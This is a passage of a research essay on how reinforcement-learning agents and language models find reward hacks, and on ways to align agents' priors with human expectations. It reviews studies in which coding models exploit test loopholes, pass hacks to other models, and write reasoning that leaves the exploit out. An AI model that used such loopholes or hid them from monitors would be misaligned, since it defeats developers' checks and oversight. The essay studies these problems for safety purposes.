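Training on the real rules also helped with the invented ones. The best version of the model trained only on real regulations scored more than 15 points higher on each invented set than a model trained directly on that set. This suggests the model learned a skill that carries over from one rule system to another, although picking the best version afterwards makes the advantage look larger than it is.

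### Exploits that nobody recognises

All of this evidence may be biased toward exploits that people and monitoring programs can understand, because those are the ones they notice. A language-model agent could be exploiting numerical accidents as often as the simulated creatures did, and most reports would still be about copied answers and altered tests.

The design of some of these studies makes the problem worse. Thaman's rules recognise six categories of exploit and might miss any other kind, so Thaman calls the reported rates lower bounds. SocioHack's simulator reduces every plan to a list of actions written in advance, so it can't register an unnamed exploit of the rules. METR worked with OpenAI to search o3's private reasoning for signs of reward hacking, but that method can find only exploits that the model has put into words.

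METR's two other methods allow a rough estimate of how many cases were missed. One picked out suspiciously high scores, and the other asked a language model to read the runs. On a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking, the language model found two more, and the score check found one more. If the methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate would be about six cases in total, one more than the five they found. But people reviewed everything that either method flagged, so both methods might have missed an exploit that the reviewers couldn't understand, and the estimate would not account for it.

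A better check tests whether the result fails, which doesn't require knowing how the agent produced it. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents difficult programming problems and held back some of the tests. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspicious even if nobody understands why it fails. On 145 problems with clear specifications, three agents produced nine such programs in total. Human reviewers could explain all nine. Four were honest attempts, two were reward hacking, and three relied on crude shortcuts, such as solving small cases properly and guessing a fixed answer for large ones.

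That is the best evidence here against the objection, though it covers a narrow kind of task. Programming tests usually demand an exact answer, which leaves little room for a numerical accident. The check would miss an exploit that also worked on the hidden tests, and it missed three of one agent's shortcuts because the test cases were poorly distributed. The reviewers found those three through an AI judge. Gabor and colleagues checked only some programs by hand, then assumed that unflagged programs were legitimate.

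The pattern has known exceptions. Developers often train language models against a learned reward model, a network that imitates human ratings. Çağatan and Zhao note that a language model can learn to earn high ratings from such a network with incoherent text, which nobody would write as a way of cheating. A reward model approximates human judgment much as a simulator approximates physics, and with enough training, a language model can find inputs where the approximation fails. Many exploits of human preferences are still easy to understand, such as flattery and excessive length, which Liu and colleagues mention.

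SocioHack's simulator is also a learned judge, so the model might have found wording that misled it. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing the model pairs of plans and asking which would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. They took this as evidence that the model was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator's preferences. However, reinforcement learning can reward wording without the model learning to predict its effect, just as an evolved creature can exploit a collision bug without any concept of collisions. Human annotators also rejected about 10 percent of the simulator's readings of plans, so it made mistakes that training could have reinforced.

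A language model can write a program that runs a numerical search. The model's prior shapes the program, but the search may try millions of values without that prior. If the scoring code rounds its results, the search could settle on values that pass only because of the rounding. We should expect such a system to find exploits like those of Sims's swimming creatures, even though a language model wrote the code.

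Legible exploits can also become harder to recognise during training. Liu and colleagues extended five of their runs from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model continued to produce loopholes as new rules closed the old ones. Some later plans kept the original trick but described it in more compliant-sounding language. When the researchers asked the model to judge its own loopholes, it flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitative.

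To test whether pretraining favours named exploits, researchers could plant two exploits in the same task, one that people often describe and one that depends on an arbitrary number. Both would take the same number of tokens to write and earn the same score. The environment would record each use, so detection wouldn't depend on a reader understanding what the agent did. If the pretrained prior is responsible, the agent should find the familiar exploit much earlier, and that lead should shrink when the agent can test thousands of numbers with a single command.

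## How training changes which exploits are within reach

Reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only if the model produces that exploit at least once during training.

Suppose a training run has 625 updates with 256 attempts each, for a total of 160,000 attempts. If the starting model gives an exploit a probability of one in a million, the exploit would appear 0.16 times per run on average, and it would never appear in about 85 percent of such runs. An exploit with a probability of one in a thousand would appear 160 times on average. It would first appear after about four updates on average, leaving more than 600 updates to reinforce it.

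Anything else a model learns can make an exploit more or less likely before the model first uses it. Researchers can also make the exploit more likely by telling the model about it before training starts, which directly tests how much the prior matters.

### Telling a model about exploits

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic mainly studied whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks goes on to misbehave elsewhere. To get a model that cheated, they told it about some exploits, either in the prompt or by training it on invented news articles, blog posts and research papers that mentioned them. The model processed these synthetic documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

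Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a replication at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The tasks were programming problems with three known loopholes in the testing. A program could exit with a success code before any test failed, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or add a settings file that makes failed tests show up as passed.

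After training on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing these loopholes, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25 to 30 percent of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent for models without this training. Their behaviour changed much less. Without any hint in the prompt, they used the exploits very rarely, while the original models never did.

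Reinforcement learning then had attempts at hacking to reinforce. Both Olmo models reliably learned to hack from the documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did in two runs each. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them, even though the prompt also included an instruction not to.

The sampling threshold predicts the Olmo results, since training can reinforce an exploit once it comes up even very rarely. The GPT-OSS results are harder to explain. Those models had already been through OpenAI's post-training, whereas the Olmo models started from an earlier stage, so the exploits may have come up too rarely in the GPT-OSS runs for training to reinforce them. Golechha and colleagues closed the loopholes in their control runs, so those runs don't show whether a model with no prior information about the exploits would have found them anyway.

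*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The researchers used the same three loopholes and trained four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first on synthetic documents and then with 500 reinforcement learning updates. All four learned to hack. The researchers also trained versions of two models with only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. These rarely passed the tests even when the loopholes were open. Any working exploit would have passed, so neither the knowledge from the documents nor the reward produced much hacking by itself.

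The main experiment tested whether one model's exploit could spread to other models. A second model, not trained to hack, received some of the first model's passing programs and then wrote a solution to a different problem. The table gives the percentage of the second model's programs that were confirmed hacks after it received ten examples from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Model that saw the examples | Source had reinforcement learning only | Source had documents only | Source had both |
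|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 2.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Examples in the prompt evidently changed what some of these models would try, without further training. GPT-5.5 programs well, so its low rate probably reflects unwillingness to copy the exploit rather than difficulty in doing so.

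The form of the exploit also made a difference. The Qwen model mostly used the settings file, while a Gemma model trained in the same way mostly used the early exit. Ten examples from Gemma led Opus 4.7 to hack in only 18.6 percent of programs. Hu and colleagues suggest that a settings file looks like reusable test equipment, whereas a bare exit command looks unrelated to the problem. Both source models had read documents about all three loopholes, so their existing habits or luck in the early updates may have affected which one each used first.

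The researchers also passed programs down a chain of models, each learning from the one before. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs are hacks and each model sees k of them. The chance of seeing a hack is then about kx. If a model that sees one copies it with probability θ₁, and otherwise solves the problem honestly with probability u₀, the fraction of hacks in the next set of passing programs is about

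(kθ₁ / u₀) × x.

The hacks spread if the factor in brackets is above one. With five examples and a 6 percent chance of copying, the factor is 0.5 on problems that models solve honestly 60 percent of the time, and 3 on problems they solve honestly 10 percent of the time. On hard problems, a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro models amplified the early exit and added comments that justified it more persuasively. When Qwen3-235B saw ten programs from the sixth model in the chain, it hacked in 87.1 percent of its own programs, compared with 15.6 percent after seeing examples from the original Gemma model.

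Training documents can also affect how soon a model starts hacking. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program couldn't pass. They compared it with a copy that had first been trained on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. Nearly every run of that copy was hacking after 10 to 15 updates, while the original learned to hack more slowly, and in some runs never did. In both groups, the runs that learned to hack ended with hacking rates near 100 percent.

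The prompt had described the exploits to both groups, so knowledge alone can't explain the difference. The documents also expressed approval, and Jose and Stastny attribute the faster learning to both knowledge and approval. As with METR's human testers, it is hard to tell from the number of hacks how much is due to willingness and how much to ease of discovery.

### The first use and the second

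In those experiments, researchers supplied the exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, instead planted exploits in text games and let the models find them. In one game, based on Wordle, the model could also browse a small file system where one file contained the secret word. The software recorded a hack whenever the model opened that file.

Three models each played 20 series of ten games, with memory of the earlier games in each series. They often played several games before first opening the file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Two other models never opened it in this setting.

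The models' weights didn't change between games, so this learning differs from reinforcement learning. But it shows how the 1/p rule fails once an observer remembers what worked. The model has to search for the file the first time, but in the next game it only has to remember where the file was. In one case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that a file had helped in the previous game and set out to check whether the same approach would work again.

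Roth and colleagues point out that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and that the prompt did not forbid it. But curiosity is a better explanation for opening the file once than for opening it nine more times.

They also varied how well the file was hidden. At the easiest level, the prompt gave its location. At the next, the model had to list its own folder, and at the hardest it had to search many folders and decrypt the file. Hacking became less common as the file became harder to find. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never at any other level. Listing a folder is easy for these models, so they may have taken the prompt's mention of the file as permission to use it. If so, the sharp drop is weak evidence about how the difficulty of searching affects hacking.

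### From a first success to a habit

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the exploit a model is most likely to produce at the start of training is often not the first to take over, although a search-cost account suggests it will be. They recorded 325 training runs of two small Qwen models on programming problems. In the main set of runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program but didn't show the function, so a model could write its own lenient version.

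An honest solution and a successful hack earned the same reward. This avoids a problem with CoastRunners, where the loop earned more than the race, so the agent would have settled on the loop even if it had found the race first.

Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training update at which at least half of the sampled attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training could reach onset substantially later than one that hacked less. For the same starting model, the time of onset also varied widely with the learning rate, the order of problems and the number of attempts per problem. It differed even between runs with identical settings.

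A simple model of training helps to explain why. Suppose every update multiplies the probability of each strategy y by a factor that depends on its reward r(y), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After t updates,

π_t(y) = π₀(y) × exp(η t r(y)) / Z_t.

Here π₀ is the starting distribution, η is the size of each update and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. This is exponential reweighting. The same formula, with 1/β in place of ηt, gives the best policy for an agent that maximises its expected reward minus β times the relative entropy from its prior, the distance measure introduced earlier.

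A strategy that starts with probability zero stays at zero, and the probabilities of two strategies with the same reward keep the same ratio throughout training. If an exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, each update multiplies the exploit's odds by e^η. An exploit with starting probability p therefore reaches a probability of one half after about ln(1/p)/η updates.

For η = 0.1, an exploit that starts at one in a thousand takes about 69 updates. One that starts at one in a million takes about 138, only twice as long, because the formula credits every strategy in every update, as if the model made infinitely many attempts. A real run credits only the attempts it has sampled, and it may never sample a very rare exploit. A low prior is therefore a severe obstacle until the first success, after which it slows learning only fairly mildly.

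In the same model, a less likely exploit can overtake a more likely one if its odds grow modestly faster. With η = 0.1, an exploit that starts at 1 percent reaches 50 percent after about 46 updates, and one that starts at 2 percent takes about 39. If the first exploit's odds grow a quarter faster, it takes only about 37.

The amount of search an exploit takes therefore predicts when it is likely to turn up, but predicting when it will take over also requires knowing how fast its use grows. Deng and colleagues' runs used a common training method called GRPO. Under this method, an exploit's growth depends on what else the model tries. GRPO generates several attempts at the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a hack is the only success in a group of 16, it scores about 3.9.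 If eight honest attempts also succeed, the hack scores about 0.9.

Hacks therefore gain most on problems the model can't yet solve honestly. That may be why hacking began earlier when the model was given easy problems first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the hacks.

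Generating more attempts per problem can also make hacking start earlier in training. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of containing a hack, about 8 percent of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one, compared with about 27 percent of groups of 64.

Hacks probably beat honest solutions that earn the same reward partly because they carry over better from one problem to the next. The formula doesn't explain this advantage, since it keeps the ratio of hacks to honest solutions constant on any one problem. A lenient run_tests() works on almost any problem, whereas an algorithm for colouring a grid helps with only a few. In DreamCoder's terms, the hack is an abstraction that the model can reuse everywhere, so each success with it makes it more likely on other problems too.

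In a second set of runs in the same study, the prompt asked for minimal code that passed a few visible examples. At first, most programs that passed only those examples were ordinary attempts with mistakes. Programs that listed the expected answers, a less obvious exploit, were much rarer, but they came to dominate training. A mistaken algorithm that happens to pass on one problem is unlikely to help with the next, while listing the answers works wherever the examples are visible.

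To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten real runs of the smaller Qwen model. The simulator starts from each problem's initial log probabilities and adds an offset learned from the outcomes of earlier attempts. This has the same form as exponential reweighting, except that an outcome on one problem can change the offsets on others. They then used the simulator to predict the typical onset for eight training setups of the larger model, with an average error of 11.3 percent. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 23.5 percent.

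Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight setups, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold and the study assigned the last step to any run that didn't. Without that setup, the simulator is still more accurate, with an average error of about 13 percent against 27 percent for the other method. But it needs real runs on the same pool of problems, which a designer facing a new task wouldn't have.

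### Sharpening what is there, or adding to it

If training only reweights what the starting model already does, a designer could in principle find every exploit before training by sampling the starting model often enough. Researchers disagree about whether training only reweights existing behavior, though their debate is mostly about problem solving rather than exploits.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning of this kind mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They compared models' pass@k before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them.

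Reweighting can easily have this effect. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, and training on other problems lowers that to 0.05 percent because the model now rarely tries the method this problem needs. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 92 percent to about 12 percent, even if its average single-attempt score across all problems has risen a lot because it has become better at the methods it uses most.

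Some of the evidence on the other side comes from longer training. In the same year, researchers at Nvidia reported that after more than 2,000 updates on varied tasks, a model solved some problems that its starting version failed on no matter how many attempts it made. The AuXSpec result of November 2026 also supports this side, with 33 problems solved only after reinforcement learning and one solved only before it.

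A count like that is far too lopsided to be chance if the 34 problems are independent. But it doesn't refute the sharpening view, because a problem that the starting model solves once in 100,000 attempts will nearly always go unsolved in a test of a few hundred.

The two views are easier to reconcile for strategies that have several parts. Suppose an exploit has two parts, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so that the starting model produces the whole exploit once in a million attempts. A run of 160,000 attempts would probably not find it. But if the first part earns some reward by itself, training can teach the model to produce that part almost every time, and the whole exploit then has a probability of about one in a thousand. The starting model could already produce the exploit, as the sharpening view says, but only training made it likely enough to find. The Q\*bert bug was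 similar, since an agent could find it only after learning to finish the first level.

There is evidence that both effects occur with exploits. Sampling alone recovered most of the loopholes that training found in SocioHack, which looks like sharpening. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and found that exploit rates rose by 32 to 170 percent. The relative rise averaged 301 percent in programming tasks and 43 percent elsewhere, which fits the heavy use of programming problems in such training. But before training, some of the models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. For those tasks, training may have supplied the ability to exploit as well as the inclination.

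A designer who samples the starting model can expect to find exploits that are already fairly likely and take little skill. To find exploits that depend on something the model hasn't yet learned, the designer would need to sample again later in training.

### Reasoning that leaves out the exploit

Training can also change how the model writes about what it is doing. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, mixed languages in its reasoning and that the reasoning was often hard to read. A model's reasoning starts out readable because the model learned from human writing, but the rewards in this kind of training usually depend on the final answer, so they don't favor readable reasoning.

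Under the reweighting formula, the ratio of readable to unreadable reasoning would stay the same if both led to equally good answers. A drift towards unreadable reasoning therefore suggests either that it sometimes works better or that the model is copying accidental features of its successful attempts. It is unclear which matters more.

In the experiments with synthetic documents, the more common problem was readable reasoning that didn't mention the exploit. Hu and colleagues had another model compare the reasoning with the submitted code in confirmed hacks. The reasoning omitted the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama and Gemma. A person who checked 150 of the Qwen labels agreed with 93 percent of them but counted somewhat fewer cases of concealment.

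The researchers' term for this, "hiding", may suggest too much. The reward required a block of reasoning in the right format but did not depend on its content. A model trained this way could keep writing its usual paragraph about algorithms while its code changed into an exit command, since nothing in training linked the two.

When the prompt described the exploits, its instructions about hacking also affected how often a model's reasoning acknowledged them. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's reasoning acknowledged the exploit in 98 percent of its hacks when the prompt asked for hacking, but in about 1 percent when the prompt forbade it. Gemma's reasoning still acknowledged the exploit in 89 percent of its hacks when the prompt forbade hacking. So the same training method can leave a model's reasoning almost useless for spotting exploits, depending on the model.

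In two comparisons with Olmo models, Golechha and colleagues found less faithful reasoning with a higher penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reverse of what one might expect. With the higher penalty, the model hacked about as often in one comparison, but its reasoning more often worked through the problem normally before it wrote a hack in the code, although the prompt had told it to keep its reasoning faithful to its output. They don't claim that the penalty caused the change in reasoning, since they hadn't repeated the comparison with enough runs. If it did, one reason might be that the penalty adds up over every word. Changing a long passage of reasoning would then incur a larger penalty than inserting a short exit command, so the model could earn the reward with a smaller penalty by leaving the reasoning alone.

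The exploits were still easy to understand. Anyone who knows how Python tests work can see what an early exit or a doctored settings file does, whatever reasoning accompanies it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have missed many of these hacks, but checking the code and running a second, stricter set of tests caught them.

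## Changing the agent's prior or the designer's expectations

If a designer and an agent find different strategies obvious, either can change. Researchers have trained agents to act more like people and to choose plans that people expect. They have also tried to teach people what the agents have learned.

### Learning from human games

The usual way to make a chess program a fair opponent for amateurs is to limit how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether a program weakened this way also plays more like a person. They sorted games from the chess site Lichess by the players' ratings and had programs guess each player's next move. They excluded the first five moves by each side, which people often memorise, and any moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

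Stockfish, a conventional program that relies on search, correctly predicted 33 to 41 percent of players' moves. Every version, however little it searched, matched the strongest players best, so limiting its search made it weaker without making it play like a weak human. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that learned by playing against itself, predicted at most 46 percent correctly.

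The researchers' own program, Maia, has a network like Leela's but learned from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Maia predicts the move a person is most likely to play in a position, without searching ahead. Each version was most accurate, at about 51 to 53 percent, on players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's blunders.

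Accuracy just above 50 percent is better than it may sound, because players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position. If 60 out of 100 players would take a piece and the other 40 would castle, no single guess can be right more than 60 percent of the time. Accuracy also counts only the first guess. A move that Maia ranked a close second is scored as a miss, even though it would hardly surprise someone using Maia to anticipate an opponent.

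Maia and Leela choose from the same legal moves, so the main difference between them is the prior. A small part of Maia's accuracy, about three percentage points, came from changing its representation to include the last six moves by each side. A successor, *Maia-2* (2024), replaced the separate versions with one model for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games.

### How far a search may stray

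When McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia search ahead, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of search on accuracy depends on how closely the search follows the human prior. Like AlphaGo's, their search gives a bonus to moves that the prior rates as likely, and a larger bonus keeps the search closer to Maia's predictions. The table gives the percentage of human moves predicted correctly.

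| Players' rating | Maia alone | Bonus weight 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

The gains are small, but the margin of error is only about 0.1 points. Search improved predictions most for the strongest players, probably because they calculate further ahead themselves. It also made the program much stronger. With some settings, the program won more than 90 percent of its games against the same network without search, and still predicted human moves better than that network did.

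Jacob and colleagues also used an explicit penalty for leaving a human-like policy. The agent maximises

u(π) − λ D(π‖τ),

where u is its expected reward, τ is a policy learned from human play, D is the relative entropy and λ sets the size of the penalty. They tested this on Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who all move at once, in a version without negotiation. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. A much lighter penalty, λ = 0.001, gave a slightly higher score than having no penalty at all. The other players in these games were programs, many of them trained on human play, so it may have helped the agent to think along the same lines.

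The penalty limits how far the final choice can move from the prior, but doesn't change the prior itself. If a move is worth g more than each of its equally good alternatives, the best policy multiplies the move's prior odds by e^(g/λ), the same exponential reweighting formula as before. Suppose people would play a move once in 10,000 times, and it raises the chance of winning by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays it about once in 3,700 times. With λ = 0.01, the agent plays it about 69 percent of the time.

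The same calculation applies to exploits. An exploit that no person would try, such as one that relies on a simulator bug, starts with very low odds, so a heavy penalty suppresses it, along with any brilliant move that people would rarely consider. But the penalty does little against an exploit that people often think of, such as changing a failed test. This may be why a similar penalty barely changed the number of loopholes the model found in SocioHack.

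### Goals suggested by a language model

Imitation requires records of people doing the task. When there are none, a language model can supply general knowledge about what people would try. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tested their version of this idea, ELLM, on Crafter. Crafter is a simple two-dimensional game, similar to Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters.

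At each step, a program described the agent's situation in words, and Codex, a language model from OpenAI, suggested what to do next. The agent received a reward if a description of its next action was close enough in meaning to a suggestion. It could earn each reward only once per episode, so it had to keep trying other things. During this practice, it received no reward for achieving the game's own goals.

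The researchers had added many pointless actions to the game, such as trying to eat a zombie. About 65 percent of the suggestions were sensible and possible at that moment. An agent trained on the suggestions unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for anything new unlocked fewer than three, while one with a perfect list of sensible goals unlocked about nine.

ELLM's advantage seems to come from the language model's prior over goals, not from a better vocabulary. One of the novelty-seeking agents had the same actions and could earn a reward for any goal that the game's verbs and nouns could express, including drinking a tree. Practice then turned this prior into one over actions. When the researchers trained a new agent on a specific task, they took half of its exploratory actions from the practised policy instead of choosing them at random.

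The researchers also tried ELLM on a simulated robot that had to tidy a house using low-level movements. The language model was good at spotting misplaced objects but identified only 50 to 88 percent of the right places for them, depending on the task. Some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living room table. The answer key came from a survey of people, who don't all agree about where a vase should go.

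### Choosing the plan that people expect

An agent can also keep its own knowledge of a task and choose a plan that an observer would find less surprising. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, call such plans explicable. Their robot looks for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π_H),

where π_H is the plan that the observer expects, dist measures how much the two plans differ, and α sets how much that difference matters.

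One of their examples is a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or smash the bulbs. Suppose the robot has trouble moving around, so closing the blinds has a cost of 5 and smashing the bulbs has a cost of 2. The observer expects the robot to close the blinds, so that plan has a distance of 0, and smashing the bulbs has a distance of 1. Adding α times the distance to the cost gives 5 for the blinds and 2 + α for the bulbs, so the robot closes the blinds only if α is greater than 3. Somebody has to choose α because the formula combines two separate aims into one number, which *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges is a simplification.

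Zhang and colleagues had a real robot build towers from blocks that looked the same, although some were much heavier than others. The least-effort plan was sometimes to leave a heavy block where it was and stack light ones on top, even if this took more moves. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot following either the least-effort plan or the explicable one. They could see the purpose of 77.8 percent of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3 percent in the explicable ones, and rated the plans 6.9 and 9.7 out of 10, respectively. The researchers had picked problems where the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would usually be smaller.

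The onlookers didn't know which blocks were heavy, so they preferred the plan that took more work, and the robot followed it to fit their mistake. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which the expectation was more sensible. A delivery robot could save a trip by carrying a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but the model of what people expected penalized this because the drink might spill. The formula treats both cases the same because it measures how far a plan is from what people expect, not whether they are right to expect it.

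The distance between two plans is also hard to define. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes in three small movements to the left. People expect it to signal first. If it signals afterwards, its plan contains the same actions as the expected one, so a measure that only compares the sets of actions gives a distance of zero. The researchers therefore added two measures, one that compares which steps make later ones possible and one that compares the situation after each step, and combined all three to fit people's ratings.

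For the driving tasks, the model of what people expect was based on a survey of 20 drivers, leaving out two questions on which the drivers were divided. People rated the resulting plans as more explicable than the lowest-cost plans in all 13 test problems, and in seven of these the explicable plan had a higher cost.

### Explaining the difference

If the agent's plan is better than the one the observer expected, it may make more sense to change the observer's expectations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues do this in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) by looking for the smallest correction to the observer's model that makes the agent's plan look optimal.

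They write a model as a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The observer's list may differ from the robot's. A complete explanation is a set of corrections after which no plan in the observer's model is cheaper than the robot's plan. The shortest such set is

the smallest |Γ(M̂) Δ Γ(M_H)| for which C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂).

Here M_H is the observer's original model, M̂ is the corrected one, and the term in bars is the number of statements on which they differ. C(π, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and C*(M̂) is the lowest possible cost in that model.

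For example, a robot called Fetch moves a block by picking it up, tucking in its arm, moving to another place and putting the block down. A person who doesn't know that Fetch could topple over with its arm out sees no reason for it to tuck in its arm. To correct this, it is enough to tell the person that Fetch must tuck in its arm before moving.

The robot must also crouch before it moves, but tucking in the arm makes it crouch automatically. The person can understand the plan without knowing this, but if she later hears that the robot must crouch, she may expect a separate step for it and find the plan odd again. Explaining from the start that the robot must crouch to move, and that tucking in the arm makes it crouch, takes longer but prevents this.

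In tests on two kinds of planning problem, the models had ten differences, and the shortest explanation needed only one to three of them. In a third kind, the models had five differences, and the shortest explanation needed four or all five. Finding the shortest explanation can take a lot of computation. In one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and nearly two hours with ten.

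There may be several shortest explanations, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people don't value them all equally, even when they are equivalent in theory. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. They point out that without this restriction, a planner could make its plan look optimal by telling the observer something false.

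The method could explain the boat's loop in CoastRunners briefly. If the observer thinks the goal is to finish the race, the main correction is that the goal is to score points. However, someone has to find the loop before the method can explain it. The OpenAI team knew that the reward was the game's score and still didn't think of the loop. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the observer can plan as well as the robot once her model is right, but most designers can't search as many possibilities as the agents they train.

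### Learning a program's ideas

These corrections also assume that the observer and the agent share a vocabulary. The person watching Fetch already knows what a tucked arm is, but an agent that learned by itself may use concepts that people have no words for.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. It introduced a method for extracting new concepts from the program and illustrated each one with typical positions. Four top grandmasters got better at solving these positions. This suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero discovered, so the study comes closer than the others to changing the human's representation. But only four players took part, and solving positions selected to illustrate an idea is easier than noticing during an ordinary game that the idea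 applies.

Professional Go players may have learned from programs on a larger scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to judge their quality. After such programs appeared, the players' decisions improved significantly. Moves not seen earlier in the recorded games became more common and became associated with better decisions.

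The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. But some players may just have copied the programs. The first professional to copy a program's favourite move would seem to have played something new and good, since another program was judging it. Copying would still change which moves professionals consider, but it wouldn't show that they understood why the moves work. The timing also can't rule out other causes, such as changes in how professionals train.

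A designer can extend her list of possible strategies without learning to think like the agent. Before using a scoring rule, she can run an optimiser against it, look at the highest-scoring results and block any exploits she finds. SocioHack worked roughly like this, since each loophole that the model exploited led to a new rule. This method reveals only the exploits that the chosen optimiser can find. A program that tries random key presses might find a collision bug but would probably never edit a test file, while a language model might edit the file but miss the bug. It therefore makes sense to use several different optimisers, including one that resembles the agent and searches longer than the agent will.

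### What agreement can cost

Suppose a task has 100 possible exploits, and a designer and an automated search would each find 70 of them. If they miss exploits independently, together they will miss about nine. If they are so similar that they find the same 70, they will miss 30. Making the search more like the designer reduces her surprise at its results, but it may also make it less useful.

Du and colleagues found a blind spot of this kind in ELLM. The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, a basic tool in Crafter, so the agent got no reward for making one. They warn that such gaps can permanently prevent an agent from learning an important skill. They propose adding rewards for novelty, which would bring back some of the undirected exploration that the suggestions were meant to replace. Other remedies are to give the language model more information about the game or to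 train it on the task.

An agent that imitates people can also learn their mistakes. Maia is useful for predicting blunders partly because it has learned to make them, but a player who wants advice would do better with Stockfish. In the game with invisible rewards, an agent that had learned from the human players would probably have gone straight to the princess and collected less reward than the agent that pressed keys at random.

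How much an agent loses by staying close to human expectations depends on the task. In Diplomacy, a light penalty for departing from human play slightly improved the score. In a two-player game such as Go, where a strong move works even if nobody expects it, a heavy penalty could rule out a move like Move 37. A designer who doesn't know in advance whether the unexpected strategies are brilliant or harmful can't choose the right penalty from the agent's prior alone.

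Kulkarni and colleagues regard explicable plans and explanations as complementary, so an agent can choose between them depending on the situation. Explanations take attention, which people may not have in an emergency, and sometimes the robot has no way to communicate. In those situations it is better for the robot to do what people expect. When there is time, the robot can propose the unexpected plan, explain it, and let people decide whether they want it carried out.

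## Whether a shared world or more search brings agreement by itself

Imitation, explanation and explicable planning all take deliberate work, but a designer and an agent might also find the same strategies without it. If both learn about the same world, they may end up with the same concepts. If both search for long enough, each may reach even the strategies it considers unlikely.

### Concepts that the world supplies

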